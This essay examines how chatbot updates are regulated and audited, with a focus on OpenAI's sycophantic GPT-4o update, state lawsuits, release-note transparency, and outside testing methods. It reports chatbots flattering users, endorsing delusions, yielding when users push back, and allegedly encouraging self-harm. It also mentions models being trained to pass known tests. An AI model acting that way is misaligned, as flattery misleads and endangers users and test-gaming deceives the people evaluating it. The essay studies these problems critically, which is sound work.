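A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing false. The usual test is whether it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a similar federal law, said in a 1980 policy statement that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. That seems to fit a behavioral update, but the statement excludes emotional effects in most cases, so a state would probably need evidence of more concrete harm, such as lost money or a hospital stay.

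The Innovation Attorney argues in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* that the GPT-4o update may have been unfair because OpenAI favored users' approval over accuracy, knew about the conflict and tested too little. People could hardly avoid a default that changed overnight. It would be harder to prove what OpenAI knew, because the company and some of its employees disagree about how clear the warnings were. It would also be hard to show which injuries came from an update that lasted only a few days. The commentary wrongly says that OpenAI cited sycophancy when it retired GPT-4o, but the company's announcement gave other reasons.

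In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the recipients and described the letter as a demand for more quality control. The attorneys general wanted companies to test for these outputs before release, accept independent audits and notify users who had received harmful outputs. The letter creates no new legal duty, but recipients will find it harder to claim they didn't know about the problem.

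The requests resembled proposals by three former federal regulators that Georgetown Law (2025) had published a month earlier. The former regulators also called for companies to recall chatbots they can't fix, publicly record who authorized each release, and publish sycophancy test results before a rollout. As an example of notifying users, they cited Flo, a period-tracking app that had to tell its users it had shared their health information.

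### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceptive and unfair practices and of creating a public nuisance, and calls sycophancy "a design feature". It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, drew people in by simulating a personal connection. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Florida wants civil penalties and a court order changing how the company operates.

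Later that month, news broke that several states were jointly investigating OpenAI (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The states are examining, among other things, whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They also allege that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to hurt themselves or others. All the states but Arizona have Republican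 attorneys general (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

These are still allegations. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average is of little use for understanding the small number of heavy users who may be most at risk.

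Florida's best evidence about tone is OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had become too supportive, which the state quotes, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The admission is good evidence that OpenAI released a sycophantic model, but not that it did so intentionally, because the company described the flattery as a side effect of training.

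Some of Florida's other evidence is weaker. The state cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio means little unless we know how often "yes" was the right answer, as it usually is when somebody asks for a translation. Florida also cites the MIT study of ChatGPT use and loneliness, which could not establish cause and effect. The British trial of companion-like models gives little support to the state's claim about memory.

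The suits may affect future updates even if no court rules on sycophancy. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. A settlement with OpenAI could likewise require it to test or announce changes to ChatGPT's personality. But the states have less leverage this time, because only eight joined the October action, compared with 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

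### Matching oversight to the size of an update

Regulators could instead focus on updates directly. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI website, proposes a way to do this based on research by the Future Society, a nonprofit. (The OECD doesn't endorse the article.) Updates that add capabilities or features, or bring a model to new platforms, would need a full risk assessment. Minor improvements would need a simpler assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety fixes. Companies would also have to document every change in a standard form and monitor its effects.

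The Future Society analyzed 143 changelogs, or lists of changes, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on improving safety or security. Updated models were 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning tasks than the versions first released, so a model can change substantially without getting a new name.

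The 61.1% is the share of updates that might increase risk, whether or not they did. It depends on a broad idea of risk, since the article's examples of updates that need a full assessment include launching the Gemini app on iPhones. The researchers could also classify only what companies chose to write down. OpenAI's note on the flattering update, for example, was so vague that the change would look minor in any changelog.

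The article opens with an invented mental health assistant that starts giving bad advice after a routine update, and compares it to the GPT-4o failure. Yet under the proposed categories, a company could call either change a minor improvement and do little or no assessment, because a change of tone adds no capability, feature or platform. The proposal would work better if the amount of review also depended on measured changes in behavior, such as in how often the model endorses a false belief.

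### Do the thresholds miss what matters?

A rule that counted only the computing power used for an update would miss a one-line edit to a system prompt, which requires no training. Existing computing-power thresholds instead mostly determine which models a law covers, and the leading chatbots' models are probably large enough to be covered. The gap for those models comes from how the laws define risk. They focus on dangers such as help with designing weapons, which making a model warmer does not increase.

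Basing these laws on capability makes sense because the worst dangers probably grow with what a model can do, and computing power is fairly easy to measure. But small companion apps can fall below every threshold, including the Digital Services Act's 45 million users, even though their customers may be unusually attached to them. Consumer protection and companion chatbot laws are therefore more useful for regulating small companies.

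### Would prior approval slow down safety fixes?

Requiring a regulator's approval for updates could have prevented the April 2025 release, if the regulator had thought to test for flattery. But if the same rule had made OpenAI wait two weeks for approval to withdraw the update, hundreds of millions of people would have had the flattering version for longer.

This is a good argument against requiring approval for every change, but a weaker one against requiring assessments. Under the EU's Code, a company assesses its own model and doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree. A fix that clearly reduces a risk also shouldn't undermine the company's earlier case that the risk was acceptable, so it shouldn't trigger a full assessment. But companies can be wrong about what counts as a fix, as OpenAI was when it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. The law could therefore let companies release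 urgent fixes immediately but require a full assessment soon afterward.

### Could rules on tone become control of speech?

A government that can punish a company for making its chatbot too agreeable might also punish it for political answers that officials dislike. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers might be deceptive under consumer protection law, the same kind of law that states are now using against OpenAI.

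American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, but left open whether it protects the output of software that only responds to users' behavior. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings might resemble either case. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against the company behind Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the question.

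Rules about process are less likely to raise constitutional problems than rules about what a chatbot may say. A law could require a company to test for sycophancy and keep the results, but let it choose the chatbot's tone. Even requiring a company to publish information can raise constitutional problems, though. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The court found that this requirement probably forced them to speak on controversial subjects.

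The choice of test questions matters for the same reason. To measure flattery, someone has to decide when the user is wrong. That is easy if a user makes an algebra mistake or thinks coughing prevents heart attacks, but a test based on disputed political opinions would let the government choose the right answers. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by limiting required tests to factual errors and conversations with people in crisis.

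## How can outsiders check what changed?

In August 2026, people noticed that ChatGPT had started to swear. While discussing an animated series with a TechRadar editor, it used the f-word to stress how awful a character was. The editor had written nothing stronger than "God damn", and colleagues had seen similar replies (TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*). Another user got a recipe with an expletive in the line about sliced green onions, according to Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which summarizes a Business Insider report. Some people liked the change, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had intended it.

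The editor suspected that the Model Spec, which OpenAI had revised that week, was behind ChatGPT's swearing. Under the Spec, the model avoids swearing by default, but context can override this, as when a user asks it to talk like a pirate. ChatGPT might have been matching its users' tone. Вильтовский's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* reports that several Reddit users thought so too, but one replied that they had never sworn at it.

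The Spec can explain why OpenAI might tolerate swearing, but not why it increased in August. OpenAI's summary of the Spec revision covers teenagers, false premises and the model's limits, but not profanity. The timing suggests that a change of model caused the increase. Early that month, free users got a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and paying users got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol the same week. In its announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised more focused answers and fewer factual errors, but did not mention swearing. OpenAI declined to comment to Business Insider.

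Someone could have narrowed this down with a fairly simple test, by running the same few thousand informal conversations through the old and new models, with the user swearing mildly in half of them. Nobody appears to have published such a test. In November, the evaluation company Vals measured swearing across many models and found that newer ones swear more. But they do it when stuck on a task, and "mostly to themselves", as the report's writer put it (TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026)), so the finding doesn't explain the onions example.

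### Did OpenAI keep its promise to announce subtle updates?

OpenAI expected the update that made GPT-4o more flattering to be fairly subtle, so it did not proactively announce it. The company then promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations, which Willison (2025) welcomed as a sign that users would finally get release notes.

Between January 22 and October 7, 2026, OpenAI announced at least nine changes to how ChatGPT's default model responds, or about one a month. Some were very small. In March, for example, it reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". But the record is scattered. The updates of June 24 and August 6 appear in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), but in late August neither was in its *Model Release Notes* (2026), where a reader would expect to find them.

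| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI told users in the release note | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant is easier to read, more natural and less reliant on bullet points | Changes in sycophancy, factual accuracy and performance in other languages |
| June 24 | It is better at following goals and constraints, and adapts when users push back | Whether it gives in when the user is wrong |
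| July 6 | A new fallback model judges tone better and makes fewer factual errors | The test results |
| August 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol has more reliable facts and more focused answers; Luna becomes the free default | A worse result on a self-harm test |
| October 7 | GPT-6 mixes text with visuals and interactive tools | How its tone differs from GPT-5.6's |

None of these notes mentions a known limitation of the model's behavior. Oddly, the May 28 note also doesn't mention sycophancy, though an OpenAI research lead posted on X that the new version had improved on it, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. Someone who read only that note would have thought the update was mostly about formatting.

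The June 24 note was the one that most needed to state a limitation. OpenAI wrote that when users push back, the model should adapt "instead of repeating its original approach". That is useful when someone is clarifying what they want from a trip, but harmful if they are wrong about a drug dose and the model gives in. The risk is known, since Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic twice as often in conversations where users pushed back. On X, OpenAI promoted the same update as making the model "much more fun to talk to" (Hall, *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here*). Paying users got it that day and free users were due to get it within a day (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*), so outsiders had almost no time to compare versions.

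In August, OpenAI disclosed a limitation in a technical report, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant in long simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The announcement linked to the report, but a parent who read only the release note would not have learned of the result.

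In a June 2025 release note, OpenAI warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice could slightly reduce audio quality and occasionally produce sounds resembling ads or background music.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI announces every update, because they can't count the ones it leaves out. It has left out at least one. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model that was less than a week old. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but automated monitoring found more flagged content. The page with that notice has no entry for the version's release, so anyone relying on the page first heard of the update when OpenAI withdrew it.

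A company also can't announce a change it doesn't know about. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on one setting, and restored it on February 4, more than three weeks later.

### Published system prompts

Anthropic has published dated system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, so anyone can compare the old and new wording. In 2025, for example, readers could see an instruction not to begin by praising the user's question. But the published text has not always included the instructions for tools such as web search, and it does not show changes made in post-training.

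xAI publishes Grok's prompts too, although the page omitted the old instructions behind the July 2025 failure. Google's notes on the Gemini app have mainly covered features, and by late 2025 it had not published the app's prompt. OpenAI announced on January 22, 2026, that it had edited GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational, but did not include the text.

A prompt shows exactly which words changed, and a release note gives the company's view of what users will notice, but neither measures how the model's behavior changed. The most useful notice would include both and a few before-and-after figures, such as how often each version points out a user's mistake.

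### Asking the same questions again and again

Outsiders can measure a change by asking a chatbot the same set of questions every day. In the best-known early attempt, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They reported that its accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2%, and the share of its code that ran as written from 52% to 10%.

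The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found a simpler explanation. Every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither was really working out the answer. When Chen and colleagues added numbers that weren't prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. In the coding test, the June version had begun to add formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure. GPT-4 had changed, and the change could break a program that relied on it, but the study was weak evidence that the model had become less capable.

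Later projects repeat their tests more often. By early 2026, the company MarginLab was running 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to see whether it had got worse. With 50 tasks and a success rate near half, chance can move a day's score by 14 percentage points in either direction, so only a large drop would be detectable from one day's results.

Changes in tone take even more data to detect. If a chatbot goes from pointing out the flaw in a bad plan 30% of the time to 25%, reliably detecting the drop takes about 1,250 answers from each version. A project that asked 100 questions a day would need nearly two weeks of answers from before the update and nearly two weeks from after it. At the rate OpenAI was changing its default in 2026, another update might arrive soon afterward. The questions also have to cover the right situations, because a set of polite,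 single questions could miss swearing that appears only in a long, informal chat.

Other trackers monitor the software around the model. Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) compared two snapshots of ChatGPT's website taken about two hours apart and logged changes to its feature flags, the settings that switch features on or off. This method can reveal a new button before the company announces it, but it can't show that the model has become more agreeable.

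### Is the tested model the one people use?

Researchers usually test models through the API, the interface that companies sell to developers. These tests are easy to automate, and companies often offer dated model versions through the API that stay fixed, which is how Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions. If a company keeps both versions available, anyone can rerun the comparison with better questions.

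The API can differ from the consumer product in its system prompt, memory, safeguards and even model. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Instant to developers under the name "chat-latest" (The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model*). The model behind such a name can change from one month to the next.

Checking became harder for outsiders in August 2026, when OpenAI made the updated GPT-5.6 Sol available only in ChatGPT's ordinary chat. Its coding tool and its agent for longer tasks kept the July version under the same name. A researcher who tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" outside ordinary chat would have tested a different model from the one paying users talked to there.

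Testing the consumer product directly avoids this problem but has others. The company may put the researcher's account in an A/B test without saying so, and the product's memory of one day's questions can affect the next day's answers. OpenAI's terms also forbid extracting answers automatically. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies promise not to ban or sue people for good-faith safety research. That promise would help outside testers, especially if companies also labeled every answer with the exact version that produced it.

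### What other kinds of access can reveal

| Source of evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions on the live product | When answers changed, and by how much | Why they changed; effects of memory |
| Dated model versions | Differences between models, which others can recheck | The consumer app's prompt and safeguards |
| Conversations donated by users | Changes in real, personal use | People who don't donate |
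| Audit with inside access | Intentions, training signals, unpublished tests | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Incident reports | Faults the company has recognized | Intended changes and unnoticed ones |
| Aggregate data from the company | Rare events across all users | Errors in how the company counts |

Donated conversations are the best way to study personalization, since no test account has three years of someone's chats. Users can download their ChatGPT history and give it to researchers, who can compare the same person's conversations before and after an update. But volunteers aren't typical users, and a shocking change would probably attract more of them. A donor's history also contains private information about people who never agreed to share it, such as a sister's illness. Researchers can reduce the harm by running their analysis on the donor's own computer and collecting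 only the results.

Outsiders probably need inside access to establish whether a change was intended. An auditor looking into the swearing could read the team's records of the update and check whether a reward signal favored profanity and whether testers had flagged it. In a partial attempt at this kind of audit in summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and found sycophancy in nearly all of them. But they tested through the API, so neither could inspect how the other had trained its models.

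Incident reports depend on what a company considers an incident, so swearing that the Model Spec arguably permits might never appear in one. On August 14, 2026, during the weeks when people were reporting the swearing, OpenAI reported that another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was returning malformed or unexpected responses to some requests. The fault lasted about 10 hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior (CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

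These reports can still settle a dispute. In August and September 2025, many users complained that Claude had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of saving money. The company eventually traced the problem to three software faults that its own tests had failed to catch. This confirmed that something had changed, though apparently not to save money.

Outsiders could use aggregate data from companies to study events too rare to show up reliably in any sample they could collect themselves. For each version of a model, a company could publish the share of conversations in which the model endorses a delusion, without releasing any conversation. The EU's Digital Services Act may give researchers a right to some data of this kind, but the data they receive could be wrong. In 2021, researchers discovered that a large dataset Facebook had given them for studying misinformation left out about half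 of its American users.

### Lessons from studying social media

Academics in the 2020 Meta election studies had more inside access than any outside researcher has had to a chatbot update. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, independently observed the project. In a 2023 article in Science, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. Meta's staff handled the data and knew what existed, so the academics could not always know what to ask for. Meta could also decide whether to allow another such project.

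Browser extensions, which several of the feed experiments used, don't require the platform's permission. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* that an extension can also reword posts and add survey questions. But it has access only to what the platform has already chosen to send, and it can't reveal platform-wide effects.

Researchers could adapt this to chatbots, although nobody appears to have done so for a large trial of tone. With a volunteer's consent, an extension could pass each ChatGPT reply through a second model that made it slightly warmer or plainer. Researchers could then test a small change on people's own questions for months. But the rewriting would delay each reply, and most extensions don't work in phone apps. ChatGPT would also continue the conversation from its original wording, which the volunteer hadn't seen, so large rewrites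 would soon cause confusion.

A platform can still obstruct research that doesn't need its permission. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political ads that volunteers saw. Facebook said it was protecting privacy. Legal protection therefore matters even for research that requires no data from the company.

### Who gets a say in the default?

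Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how their models should behave, but that is different from letting them check what changed.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the ideas in the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained a small experimental model on the public's rules, and it showed less social bias than a similar model trained on the company's rules and was about equally capable. When Anthropic released Claude 3 as a product in 2024, it added only one principle from the exercise, on respecting the rights of disabled people.

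In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public input. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank answers to contentious questions, then compared their choices with the Model Spec. People mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI accepted some changes and rejected others, such as allowing more political content tailored to particular audiences. In its note on the September 2025 revision, OpenAI credited the process with "several other improvements" but didn't list them.

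These exercises changed some wording, but the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to accept. A thousand people can't represent a billion users, many of whom live in countries that neither exercise covered. In both exercises, the companies also asked about general principles rather than whether a particular update should go ahead.

Public input would be most useful for decisions that evidence can't settle, such as how many more missed mistakes are acceptable in return for a more pleasant tone. A randomly chosen panel of users could set that limit after hearing the evidence, and the company could publish its reasons if it disagreed. Simply asking people which answer they prefer would work poorly because many prefer the flattering one.

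### Privacy, secrets, gaming and unread notices

Companies have good privacy reasons to refuse outsiders a copy of everyone's conversations, but those reasons mostly don't apply to totals. A small count could still identify someone, such as a count of three people in crisis in a small town. Companies can withhold small counts or add random noise to them, which hardly affects figures for millions of users.

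The trade-secret argument against disclosure is strongest for training methods, because a competitor could learn a lot from the exact weights on reward signals. An auditor can inspect those weights confidentially. The argument is weaker for system prompts, which people regularly extract from chatbots, and weaker still for the results of a sycophancy test. Publishing a prompt might help someone get around it, so a company could reasonably withhold lines on topics such as weapons while publishing those on tone.

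Companies may train their models to do well on known tests. Volkswagen went further with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An outside group can keep most of its questions secret and replace them regularly, but new questions make it harder to compare results from year to year, so a mix of old and new questions is a reasonable compromise. Conversations donated by users provide another check, because a company can't prepare for them.

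Finally, few people read release notes. OpenAI announced its changes of tone on the same page, and in the same months, as sticker packs, restaurant reservations and a way to pay in Vietnam. Reading a notice may not protect people either, since warnings about sycophancy did not reduce its influence in the experiment with 2,800 people. But notices can still work through the few who read them. The TechRadar editor looked for an explanation within days of the first swear word, and found a document that didn't quite provide one. For a change that could affect someone's safety, a company should also put a short message in the chat. If it did that for every minor change, such as a missing emoji, people would soon learn to dismiss the messages.
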